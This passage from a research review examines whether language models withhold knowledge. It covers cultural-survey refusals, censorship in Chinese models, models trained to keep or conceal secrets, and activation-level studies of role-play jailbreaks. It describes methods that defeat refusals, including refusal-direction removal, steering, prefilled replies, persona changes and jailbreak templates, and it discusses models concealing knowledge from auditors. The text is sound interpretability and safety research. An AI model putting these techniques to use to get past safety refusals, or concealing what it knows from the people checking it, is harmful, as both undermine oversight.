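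The paper also describes DPO as the main stage at which the gate appears, but in OLMo-32B the largest increase in refusals came after DPO. The pattern is not universal either, since GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than neutral ones.

### Playing a citizen or describing one

The benchmark frames each question in several ways. One names no country, another asks the model to be an average citizen of a country, and a third asks how such a citizen would answer. The last two also come in the country's language.

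| Framing | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No country named, English | 21.8% | Not given |
| Model plays the citizen, English | 24.1% | 0.684 |
| Model describes the citizen, English | 17.6% | 0.694 |
| Model plays the citizen, local language | 16.2% | 0.665 |
| Model describes the citizen, local language | 16.4% | 0.661 |

In English, role-play slightly increased refusals. Some models dropped the role and answered as an AI assistant. These results count somewhat against the idea that assigning a role gets a model to give answers it would otherwise withhold, although a role may have a different effect on harmful requests.

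Describing the citizen lowered refusals. It also improved accuracy over role-play by 0.030 on the sensitive questions, with almost no difference on neutral ones. The effect looks less specific to sensitive questions in another set of averages from the same study, where the advantage was 0.050 on sensitive questions and 0.031 on neutral ones.

Across all questions, the descriptive framing came closer than role-play to the average human answer but matched the spread of opinion slightly less well, because the model put more of its probability near the average. On the 29 sensitive questions, however, the model's probabilities were a little more spread out than under role-play.

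This framing may not release any withheld knowledge. A model that avoids voicing opinions on certain topics could refuse to answer as a Jordanian but still describe what Jordanians think, because these are different tasks. Fewer refusals also don't guarantee better answers, since switching to the local language cut refusals under role-play by a third and accuracy still fell.

Zahraei and Asgari made a testable prediction that if the descriptive framing releases accurate answers, the answers still withheld should be the less accurate ones. Under role-play, the distributions behind withheld answers were closer to the human data than those behind the answers given. Under the descriptive framing, they were further from the human data, but only for sensitive questions. Both differences were small (0.27 and 0.17 standard deviations), but this is the study's best evidence that framing releases answers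 the model already had.

A more direct test would check, for each refusal, whether the answer under the new framing is the one the model's probabilities favoured when it refused. The study lists 15 cases where a model refused as a citizen and then gave an almost perfect answer as an observer. For example, OLMo-7B-DPO wouldn't say, as a Jordanian, whether university matters more for boys, but as an observer it gave exactly the Jordanian average. All 15 answers score at least 0.97, far above the models' usual accuracy, so they can't be typical. The list also omits which answers the models' probabilities favoured when they refused.

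### Suppression or a biased picture?

A model can misreport a culture for two reasons. In suppression, the model has accurate information but leaves it out of its answers. In biased representation, the model does not withhold an answer, but its information is wrong, perhaps because that information reflects Western opinion. Changing the framing may help with suppression, but biased representation probably needs better training data.

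Zahraei and Asgari classify 11 of the 29 sensitive questions as suppression, because models often refuse them but answer accurately when they do answer. They classify nine more as biased representation, because models rarely refuse them but answer poorly. They present LGBTQ+ topics as an example of suppression and gender equality as an example of bias, but the topic averages differ only in refusals. Models refused 42% of questions on LGBTQ+ topics and 22% of those on gender equality, while accuracy was 0.58 on both. A model may well be withholding an answer that is also biased.

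Other researchers attribute more of the problem to what models have learned. *Entangled in Representations* (2025) traces Western dominance and the blurring of cultures to models' internal representations. It found less of this bias for cultures with little online text, probably because the models know little about them. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) examined training datasets and found that explicit cultural content declines sharply during post-training. They dispute the common assumption that models already have enough cultural knowledge and only need better prompts.

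Models do have some of this local knowledge, however. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues found in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that models give more local answers when the prompt states the cultural context. In *The Alignment Veto*, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions in Arabic, but on only 46.5% in English. The English answers weren't necessarily right, but the models sometimes distinguished between countries in English when they failed to in Arabic, and this failure didn't involve refusing to answer.

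### Recognising a god and naming one

A study of mythology in 18 open models makes a broader claim, that cultural knowledge reaches the end of the network and gets lost when the model turns it into words. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, took 27 roles, such as sun god, in ten traditions. This gave 270 names, nearly all of them with a documented source. They tested the models in three ways:

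| Test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A probe identifies the culture of a name in the prompt | 0.79 |
| The model picks the right name from ten options | 0.67 |
| The model produces the name unaided | 0.26 |

In every model, the most common outcome was that the probe got the culture right but the model gave a wrong name. Chelombitko and colleagues call this "decoding-suppressed".

The label is too strong, because the probe reads activations from a prompt that already contains the name. It shows that the model can link the name to a culture, not that it can recall the name. Many people could guess that Väinämöinen is Finnish without being able to name a single Finnish hero. Much of that linking can be done from spelling alone, since a classifier given only the letters of the name reaches 0.60. The multiple-choice test also supplies the name, so the drop from 0.67 to 0.26 could be just the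 difference between recognition and recall.

The wrong answers also suggest weak recall. When a model got a name wrong in all five phrasings of a question, its answers shared a first word only 1.1% of the time. If a default such as Zeus were regularly displacing the right name, the same wrong answer should recur. This pattern does appear in the multiple-choice test, where about half the errors on Roman gods were the Greek equivalent.

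The logit lens first shows the right name in the last 12% of the layers. The researchers take this as a sign that the failure is in the readout. But a late-layer clamp would make an answer disappear near the end, not appear there. Their patching experiment, which swaps activations between prompts about different cultures, also has its largest effect in the last quarter of the network. As with Oh and Attie's patches, any late replacement would partly produce this pattern.

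The best evidence for inaccessible knowledge comes from asking in a different language. Counting a name as recovered if the model gave it in either English or the culture's own language raised recovery by 8 percentage points over the better language alone. Extra English phrasings didn't explain the gain. The models therefore stored some names that English questions didn't retrieve, which looks like a retrieval problem rather than refusal.

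### What happens inside the models

Zahraei and Asgari also used probes to look for the block on the survey answers, without a base model for comparison. The probes found an inversion in layers 28–32, the last in the network. This inversion consists of negative $R^2$ scores, which mean that the probes did worse than guessing the average every time. A probe trained on a late layer could learn a reversed signal as easily as the original, so if each layer had its own probe, the negative scores suggest that the signal had become unreadable rather than reversed.

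The researchers next trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features, on layer 17 of Tulu-3-8B's 32 layers, and picked the feature that best distinguished sensitive questions. Removing that feature raised the answer digit shown by the logit lens at that layer by an average of 0.29, and had no effect on neutral questions. But when they repeated this with 30 separately trained autoencoders, the effect was positive in only 16. The result on neutral questions is also less informative than it seems, because a feature chosen for responding to sensitive questions may be inactive on neutral ones.

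A higher digit also isn't necessarily more accurate. Egyptians rated the justifiability of terrorism at 1.1 out of 10, so almost any increase on that question makes the answer less accurate.

Steering LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding or subtracting the refusal direction varied its refusal rate from 0% to 100%. The experiment used 20 questions at each steering strength, and the unsteered model refused three of them (15%). This is good evidence that the direction can cause refusals, but steering released at most three answers.

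Removing the direction from a single layer of Tulu-3-8B-DPO eliminated at least 80% of refusals at every layer tested, and 100% at layer 17 alone. However, removing random directions at that layer eliminated 88%, and in LLaMA, removing the direction was not significantly more effective than removing random ones at any layer. These refusals seem fragile, and the experiment provides little evidence about where they arise.

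Zahraei and Asgari found questions that Tulu-3-8B-DPO answered for one country and refused for another. Copying layer-18 activations from the answered run into the refused one produced an answer in 42 of 48 pairs (88%), while copying in the other direction produced a refusal in only 7. If that layer contained the decision, the refusal should have transferred about as well as the answer. Random directions one layer earlier had the same 88% success rate, so general disruption may explain much of the effect. The pairs came from eight questions, and the test counted whether the model answered, not whether the answer suited the country.

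Layers 17 and 18 are just past the middle of the network. If the gate is there, it acts before the last layers, as do the safety refusals described in the previous section.

### Stereotypes and the missing base models

A related study, *The Wrong Kind of Right* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2026), does include base models among the 25 it tested. The models read short stories containing explicit evidence against a person, then answered a yes-or-no question about that person. The correct answer was always "yes". The stories came in matched pairs, one with evidence against a member of a stereotyped group and the other with evidence against somebody else. Every model sometimes answered correctly about the other person but wrongly about the member of the stereotyped group, at rates from 4.7% to 18.9%.

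The researchers examined 30 failures from each of three open models. In all of these cases, the prompt also warned against the stereotype. In 87% of Llama's failures, 50% of Mistral's and 97% of Gemma's, the logit lens showed "yes" ahead in some middle layer before the model answered "no". This could not have happened in the control cases, because the researchers chose controls that ended in "yes".

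The failure rate rose from 1.3% in base Llama to 6.2% in the instruction-tuned version, and from 4.6% to 6.3% in Gemma. Base Mistral did the task too poorly for a useful comparison. The two halves of a pair also diverged much more in the late layers after instruction tuning. These comparisons with base models are some of the best evidence that post-training can create or strengthen a late change in a model's answer.

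Deng and colleagues then switched off the ten attention heads most closely tied to the failures. Without any change to the prompt, this corrected 83% of the failures in Llama, 80% in Mistral and 17% in Gemma. The experiment is close to the test that the clamp hypothesis needs, but "yes" is always the correct answer in this benchmark, so switching off heads that merely push the model towards "no" would give the same result. Repeating it on questions whose correct answer is "no" would show whether switching off the heads restores the model's use of the evidence or just makes it agree more often. Gemma is a problem for the hypothesis either way, because its answers diverge latest, at layer 61 of 62, yet it recovered least.

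## Political censorship and trained secrets

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort certain political topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. These topics are well documented elsewhere, so researchers can check what a model knows about them. They can check more precisely when they train a secret into a model themselves. Both settings provide good evidence that models withhold knowledge, but little evidence about which layers are involved.

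### A benchmark of censored questions

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 test questions on 12 censored topics. To make an answer key, they took 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, and split them into individual facts. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three answers and passed a check by a second model. They then collected 10 responses per question from two censored models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Another language model judged whether each response mentioned or contradicted each fact.

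The average response from the 32B model mentioned 44.9% of the facts, and 36.6% of its responses contradicted at least one. The 8B model's average response mentioned only 14.1%, and 45.4% of its responses contained a contradiction. Outright refusals were less common, at 6.4% for the 32B model and 17.6% for the 8B model.

The occasional correct answers are good evidence of knowledge, because the prompt doesn't contain the facts and many of them are too specific to guess. A model that links the dissident Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008 to Charter 08, a manifesto for political reform, must have learned that connection. For 68.8% of the facts, the 32B model gave the correct version more often than it contradicted it across ten ordinary responses, so it withholds these answers from users only some of the time.

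Mixed answers don't prove that post-training suppressed the true ones, though. A model trained on both Chinese state media and foreign reporting might reproduce either account, depending on how its response happened to begin. Comparing the Qwen models with their base versions would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include base models.

Whether a model answers can also depend on the language of the question. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that GLM-Z1, another Chinese model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused 3 of 16 questions on the same topics in Chinese. The Chinese questions were all accusatory or provocative, while the English set included neutral ones, so language may not account for the whole difference. The English answers still show that the model has a good deal of knowledge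 about the topics it refused to discuss in Chinese.

### How the choice of questions affects the results

Casademunt and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer each of 960 questions five times. A second model scored the answers for accuracy, giving 0 for a false answer, 100 for a true one and 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores and set 10 aside for tuning their methods.

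Because refusals score 50, the benchmark contains many questions that the model answers falsely and few that it reliably refuses. A question that draws three false answers and two true ones averages 40, so it ranks ahead of one that the model always refuses, which averages 50. Casademunt and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance, and expect removing the refusal direction to easily beat the other methods on questions the model always refuses.

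This limits the conclusions in two ways. If a model already gives the true answer sometimes, a method only has to make that answer more frequent, which is easier than eliciting an answer the model never gives. Also, the evidence that the model knows the answers may not extend to questions it always refuses, since it might not know the answers to some of them.

### Which methods release more facts?

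The researchers tested several families of methods for drawing out honest answers. These are the average results for single responses:

| Method | 32B: facts mentioned | 32B: responses with a contradiction | 8B: facts mentioned | 8B: responses with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 36.6% | 14.1% | 45.4% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 57.2% | 35.2% | 17.3% | 36.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it | 52.3% | 29.0% | 21.5% | 48.3% |
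| No chat format, different character | 53.5% | 16.9% | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Examples of truthful answers | 72.3% | 20.7% | 33.7% | 48.4% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 61.2% | 23.4% | 24.5% | 57.8% |
| Steering towards factual accuracy | 61.8% | 24.8% | 23.0% | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuning on general honesty | 55.4% | 32.9% | 52.3% | 37.0% |

None of the methods eliminated false answers. For comparison, GPT-4.1 mini mentioned 82.0% of the facts, and 3.9% of its responses contained a contradiction. It had an advantage, though, because the answer key came from its own responses.

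Fine-tuning the 8B model on general honesty provides the strongest evidence of hidden knowledge. The share of facts that the model got right more often than wrong across ten responses rose from 26.5% to 73.2%. The training examples were unrelated to the censored topics, so they couldn't have taught the model these facts.

Removing the refusal direction from the 8B model cut refusals from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the share of responses with a contradiction rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. So at least in this model, the false statements don't depend on the mechanism that produces refusals, and the model can still give the official account after it stops refusing.

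Some of the gains may have little to do with honesty. Examples of truthful answers worked best on the 32B model, but filling the prompt with unrelated conversations also helped considerably. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, made answers more truthful too, but not when the researchers replaced Alpaca's responses with ones written by DeepSeek, another Chinese model. They suggest that the original responses may have passed on non-Chinese values. If so, the training changed which account the model prefers to give rather than removing a block.

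The two most effective methods that don't require access to a model's internals also worked on much larger models. In DeepSeek-R1, dropping the chat format and using a different character cut the share of responses with a contradiction from 37.6% to 5.6%, while giving examples of truthful answers cut it to 13.1%. In Qwen3.5-397B, the share fell from 43.8% to 13.8% with the first method and to 31.0% with the second.

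Casademunt and colleagues say that having a model speak as another character can be very effective at removing censorship. Their results can't isolate the effect of the character, because the same method also removes the chat format, and removing that format alone changed much of the self-description in Šekrst's small models. Changing the role also doesn't always work. When the researchers had the 32B model write the user's side of the conversation, its average honesty score fell from 42.8 to 37.9 out of 100. The model usually finished the user's message and then answered it, still giving the censored account.

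The released answers also contain invented details. Asked how the Chinese authorities treated Liu Xiaobo's relatives after he won the Nobel Peace Prize, the 32B model often correctly described house arrest and surveillance but got his wife's name wrong. Her name is Liu Xia, but different responses called her Zhang Lili, Wang Jie and Zhu Yu. The response with "Zhang Lili" also said he won the literature prize, yet the scoring counted 11 facts and only one contradiction. Counting facts therefore overstates how reliable such a response is, because the scoring counts a wrong detail only if it contradicts the answer key.

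### Recognising its own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also asked each model to judge its own earlier responses, presented as if another model had written them. A model that treated the official account as true should accept its false answers, so rejecting them is evidence that it has more accurate information.

The 32B model flagged 80.9% of its untruthful responses and 8.3% of its truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy was 86.3%, not far below GPT-4.1 mini's 91.8% on the same responses. The 8B model scored 83.2%, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4.1 mini. These figures leave out responses that the researchers couldn't clearly classify as truthful or untruthful using their measures.

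However, a model could pass this test without knowing which facts are wrong. A single question covered accuracy, bias and evasiveness, so the model could flag a response just because it sounds like a government press release. Including true responses that sound official would show how much the tone matters. Recognising a false answer is also easier than producing the right one, as with the multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge.

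The 8B model did much worse when the researchers continued the original conversation and asked whether its last response had been inaccurate or biased. It flagged 20.5% of its untruthful responses but 51.6% of its truthful ones. Its judgement evidently depends on whether the response is presented as its own, although the wording of the question differed too.

The researchers also trained probes to detect dishonesty. The probes reached 71.3% on the 32B model and 82.7% on the 8B model, which the researchers take as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. But the same probes were poor at distinguishing right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, scoring 0.61 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The probes may be detecting another feature of the censored responses, such as their style.

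### Censorship between the reasoning and the answer

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the answer can leave out material that appears in the reasoning. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. Only 12 topics produced an error or an empty reply. For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. This never happened with 20 topics unrelated to China.

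The suppression here happens between the model's reasoning and its answer, not between layers. The reasoning is ordinary output, so every word of it has already passed through the model's last layers. Suppression in those layers could explain the result only if it acted on the answer and not on the reasoning.

The evidence that the model knew something it left out is also limited. Qiu and colleagues tracked words from the prompt, so finding them in the reasoning may only mean that the model restated the question. Tracking these words would also count an answer that uses a euphemism as censored, but not propaganda that repeats the topic.

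In a second test, they gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated its reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's actual answers often lacked words that V3 used, such as "transparency", "government" and "objective". But V3 received the reasoning as a new prompt and may have commented on it instead of finishing the task. The word most often missing from R1's answers was "review" or "comment", which V3 would be likely to use if it was commenting on the reasoning.

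The researchers used the company's own online service, so they can't rule out a separate filter between the model and the user. At least four of the 12 failures returned an error about risky content, which suggests such a filter.

Counting refusals would miss most of this censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that four Chinese models deflected in 23% of their answers to political questions in Chinese and 2% in English. They might direct the user to official channels, for example, or offer only heavily qualified help. In Frank's tests, Qwen3-8B refused 4 of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, while two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none. The newer models instead got the highest possible score for following the government's line, although a single language model assigned these scores.

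### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers have to infer what a model knows about political topics. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* by training models to keep a secret. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of Taboo in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word didn't appear in the fine-tuning data, so each model had to work it out from example hints.

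The researchers then looked for the word inside the network while the model gave hints. They used the logit lens and a sparse autoencoder, the tool that splits activations into simpler features. Both methods read layer 32 of 42:

| Method | Secret found in at least one of ten responses |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% of models |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% |
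| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% |

So the word could often be read inside the network, but it could be guessed from the hints even more often. It isn't surprising that a model represents a word while describing it.

A larger study by the same group, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), examined the more important case, in which the model refuses to reveal the secret. The group found that training only on the game had biased the earlier models' activations towards the secret, which made it unrealistically easy to read. They therefore trained new Taboo models with ten times as much unrelated conversation as game data. When these models were asked directly for the secret word, nearly all the group's methods failed to recover it.

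They suggest that a model can refuse such a request without retrieving the secret word. The word would then be stored in the model's weights but absent from its activations during most refusals. The model can still use the word to give hints, so training hasn't erased it. A late-layer clamp wouldn't explain these refusals either, because the word would not reach the late layers. The first of the hypothesis's four claims, that the network represents the content while it evades the question, would be false for these refusals.

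Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The trained model named the Taboo word 21% of the time when given activations from halfway through the network, compared with 4% for the best earlier method. So in at least some runs, the word is present well before the last layers. In the other 79% of runs, the word may have been absent, or the trained model may have missed it.

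Secrets were much easier to extract from two other kinds of model in the larger study. One learned the user's gender but denied knowing it, and the other followed an encoded instruction that it wouldn't reveal. Writing the start of the model's reply for it, or having it write the user's side of the conversation, uncovered both secrets more than 90% of the time. Writing the user's side failed on the censored Qwen models, so political censorship seems less closely tied to the assistant's role than these artificial secrets. Results from models trained to keep secrets may therefore overstate how easily a change of role releases knowledge in other models.

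### Detecting concealment from the text alone

An auditor without access to a model's internals has to rely on its text. *Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) trained or prompted models to conceal what they knew about a topic, such as athletes or wars. It then asked them for short stories on unrelated subjects and trained a classifier to distinguish these from stories by unmodified models.

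The classifier was about 98% accurate for models trained to conceal and 63% accurate for models only instructed to conceal (guessing gives 50%). The trained models wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, so the classifier may have detected damage from the training rather than concealment.

For instructed models, detection became harder as the models grew. It was no better than chance for Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, even when the classifier had trained on text from the model under test. Ashok and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at concealing knowledge. But a story about something else would not be expected to reveal what a model knows about athletes. Larger models may follow the instruction more precisely, changing their answers about athletes but not their stories. The study examined only text, so it provides no evidence about which layers are involved.

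### How deep is the block?

Most of these studies can't locate a block because they compare only what models write. Even the methods that change the network give little evidence of where a block might be. Casademunt and colleagues tried steering at 50% and 75% of the way through their models, but not in the last layers. They also tested models whose refusal direction had been removed from the weights throughout the network.

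The first Taboo study has the result that looks most like suppression in the last layers. In one example, the secret word "smile" becomes likely at layers 30–37 of 42 but never appears in the text. The larger study found that fine-tuning strongly suppressed the English word itself, and that asking for the secret in another language worked better. A block on particular words rather than their meaning could plausibly sit near the output. However, neither study disabled any part of the last layers to test whether the model would then say the word.

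Frank's work on political censorship suggests that it arises in the middle of the network. In four models with 28 to 40 layers, removing a direction for politically sensitive content worked best at layers 10–18 and less well at later layers. Frank concludes that the response is already determined by the late layers, and that removing the direction lets most of the models answer accurately.

The second conclusion is much weaker than the first. Across the three models that Frank considers successes, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, only 1% of the altered answers were accurate, and 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank argues that this model's factual knowledge is entangled with the censorship. But the intervention subtracted $\alpha$ times the component along the direction, where $\alpha = 1$ removes it exactly.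 Refusals disappeared only at $\alpha = 8$, which reverses the component and makes it seven times as large ($1 - 8 = -7$). Some of the wrong events could therefore come from damage to the model, although an intervention on the safety refusal direction produced none.

A second study, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), looked for the components that turn sensitive content into a refusal in Qwen3-8B. It identified an attention head in layer 17 of 36 as the most likely trigger. Disabling this head weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads that push towards refusal. The trigger's own effect is small, since swapping its activations between sensitive and ordinary prompts closed only about 1% of the gap between them. The model refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts, so these measurements mostly concern a tendency towards refusal that didn't lead to one.

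The head with the largest direct effect on the output was in the last layer, while the suspected trigger, an earlier head, ranked 149th out of 1,152 on the same measure. A study that measured only direct effects would have placed the block in the last layer and missed the earlier head that helps trigger it.

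## What role-play and fiction change inside the model

Under the late-layer clamp hypothesis, a story or an assigned role releases an answer the model had already formed. Researchers can check this by comparing a model's activations on the same request with and without the story or role. Nearly all of these studies use harmful requests, because it is easy to count how often a model switches from refusing to answering.

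### Three accounts of framing

Framing could turn a refusal into an answer in at least three ways:

- It removes a block. The network prepares the same answer with or without the story, and the story disables the mechanism that kept the answer out of the text.
- It weakens the link between recognised harm and refusal. The model still registers that the request is harmful, but this has less influence on its reply, so a refusal never fully forms.
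- It changes which character is answering. The model writes what somebody other than its usual assistant would say, and this character may have different values and beliefs.

A toy model helps to keep these apart. Suppose a model refuses whenever a score $s$ is above zero, where

$$s = b + w\,h$$

Here $h$ is how harmful the request seems, $w$ is how much that counts, and $b$ is a general readiness to refuse. A weakened link means a smaller $w$. A reckless character could have a lower $w$, a lower $b$ or both, and a cautious character could have higher values. If framing only disables a block near the output, $s$ stays above zero but no longer controls what the model writes. Framing could also lower $h$, in which case the model has misjudged how harmful the request is.

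### An early comparison of jailbreaks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested 25 types of jailbreak on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to see whether the types had anything in common. Some used fiction or an assigned persona, and others used an unusual output format or a string of apparent nonsense. For each type that worked, the researchers computed a jailbreak vector, the average difference that the jailbreak made to activations in the model's middle layer.

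The vectors were fairly similar, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers then retested successful jailbreaks, this time subtracting the vector for a single jailbreak type, often not the type being tested. Depending on the vector and the model, an average of 0–14% of the jailbreaks still worked, compared with 57–71% after subtracting a random vector.

This suggests a shared mechanism, though perhaps not a very informative one. Each vector comes from comparing prompts the model mostly answers with prompts it mostly refuses, so all of them should contain whatever separates answering from refusing.

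Ball and colleagues also found that effective jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal in most of the models, although a bigger drop didn't mean a more effective jailbreak. In the toy model, this looks like a lower $h$. But they mainly measured harmfulness at the end of the instruction, where activations also reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so some of the drop may have been a drop in the refusal signal.

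### The same request with and without a role

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) measured refusal separately from recognition of harm. They took 920 harmful requests from the standard benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They put both versions into four role-play templates, each with a persona, a scenario and instructions. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B.

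The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without a template, depending on the model and benchmark, and between 0% and 10.4% with one, averaged over the four templates.

This comparison is confounded for Llama and the two Qwen models, because their bare requests came with a short system message (a standing instruction placed before the user's text) and their framed requests did not. Gemma had no system message in either condition, and its refusals also fell. When the researchers kept the system message the same throughout a separate set of runs, the refusal rate of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%. Removing the message therefore can't explain most of the change in behaviour, although it could have affected some of the internal measurements in Llama and Qwen.

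The separate runs also tested each part of the templates alone. The three models gave harmful help in 13.9% of their replies to bare requests. Adding only the persona raised this by 3.7 percentage points, only the scenario by 5.4 and only the instructions by 12.5. The full template raised it to 80.2%. If the separate effects simply added up, the figure would be about 35%. Adding them as log-odds, which allows for percentages having a ceiling, gives about 41%.

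The scenario and the instructions have much more effect together than separately. This counts against a simple "fiction switch", because the scenario alone should have been enough to trigger it. However, the size of the interaction depends on how a language model labelled harmful help, and it marked 16% of its labels as uncertain in the larger data set that includes Qwen3. In the worst case, the extra effect of the combination could disappear.

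The refusal rate alone also didn't determine how often replies were harmful. Two pairings of template parts had almost the same refusal rate, 23.6% and 23.7%, but produced harmful help in 50.5% and 65.8% of replies. Part of framing's effect must therefore occur after, or apart from, the decision to refuse.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

To see what changes inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues took the difference between average activations on the harmful requests and on their harmless counterparts, much as for the refusal direction. Let $r$ be this harmful–benign contrast for bare requests and $\delta$ the same contrast for framed ones. Their score measures how much of the original contrast survives along its original direction:

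$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

(The study adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before, and 0 means none of it is left in that direction.

The researchers computed the score at two places in the prompt. At the tokens of the request itself, they call it harmfulness retention. At the markers that open the assistant's reply, just before the model writes anything, they call it refusal transfer. They also separated requests that the model still refused inside the template from those where the template reversed the refusal:

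| Benchmark and outcome | Contrast at the request | Contrast where the reply begins |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, refusal reversed | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, refusal retained | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, refusal reversed | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench, refusal retained | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

These ranges cover Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, with values averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. Qwen3 refused none of the framed requests, so we can't compare the two outcomes for that model. Some of the groups with retained refusals are very small, but the gap between outcomes persisted when the researchers excluded the smallest ones.

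When the model doesn't refuse, the contrast is much weaker where the reply begins, though it is about the same at the request as when the model refuses. Chowdhury and colleagues call this "safety-relay attenuation", since information about harm seems to reach the reply in weakened form. In Llama on AdvBench, the contrast where the reply begins shrank to 29% of its original size and had a cosine similarity of 0.47 with its original direction. Multiplying the two gives 0.13, close to the measured 0.14, so shrinking contributed more than rotation.

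The toy model shows why this looks like a weakened link. Subtracting the harmless version of a request cancels $b$, leaving $w$ times the difference in apparent harm. Dividing the score at the reply by the score at the request then gives a rough estimate of how much of $w$ remains. On AdvBench, the estimate is 13–18% when the model stops refusing and 36–41% when it still refuses.

These numbers shouldn't be taken too literally, however. If the activations at the start of the reply mainly reflect the decision to refuse, the contrast has to be small whenever the model answers both versions. A lower $b$ could also make the contrast small, by bringing both versions below the threshold. The strong contrast at the request is partly guaranteed too, because activations at each position in the prompt depend only on the text up to that point, so instructions that come after the request can't change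 the activations there.

The contrast also falls by at least 60% when the model still refuses. Much of the fall is therefore tied to the template rather than to compliance. Framed prompts share a lot of text, which alone could make their activations more alike by the time the reply begins.

The scores are evidence against one version of the removed-block explanation, in which the model still prepares a full refusal and the story disables only its enforcement. In that case, a strong contrast should persist where the reply begins, at least until the point of enforcement, but little of it remains in the last quarter of the network. Neither score measures the answer itself, so the study can't show whether the model had already prepared that answer when it refused the bare request.

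The pattern also appears in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which resisted more. One template raised its rate of harmful help from 2.5% to 34.2%.

### Putting the refusal back

Chowdhury and colleagues then tested whether these activations affect the outcome. While the model processed a framed request, they added the missing contrast, $r - \delta$, at the start of the reply in a single layer. At the best settings, Llama again refused 100% of requests under every template. Gemma refused between 76% and 100%, and Qwen2.5 between 71% and 100%. Qwen3's refusal rate rose by anywhere from almost nothing to 100 percentage points, depending on the template. The researchers treat this test as exploratory because they built the vectors and chose the settings on the same requests they used to measure the effect.

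Reversing the internal change is therefore often enough to restore refusal. It doesn't follow that the change caused the compliance. The strength of the added vector along the original direction, before any scaling, is

$$\frac{\langle r-\delta,\, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2} = 1-\rho$$

With $\rho$ between 0.09 and 0.14, the researchers added back 86–91% of the original difference between mostly refused and mostly answered requests. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that adding a direction like this makes models refuse harmless requests, so adding it here should also produce refusals, whatever made the model comply.

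Another experiment shows how unselective such edits can be. The researchers moved the activations towards their average in a version of the prompt without the scenario, and tested this on requests that they had not used to compute the average. They left the persona out of both versions. The edit had these effects, in percentage points:

| Model | Change in harmful help on harmful requests | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
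|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +0.3 |

The more an edit reduced the model's help with harmful requests, the more it made the model refuse harmless ones. The edit therefore seems largely to raise $b$, the general readiness to refuse, since restoring $w$ should mainly affect harmful requests.

In one template without its persona, and before any edit, only 14.3% of Llama's replies to harmless requests were useful. Over half (57.4%) were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and the language model that judged them labelled 31.4% as harmful. If those labels are right, the template draws out harmful material even when the request doesn't ask for any, which would be hard to describe as releasing a withheld answer. But the researchers can't rule out that the judge mistook defensive advice for harmful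 help, and no representative human audit checked its labels.

### How deep the change is

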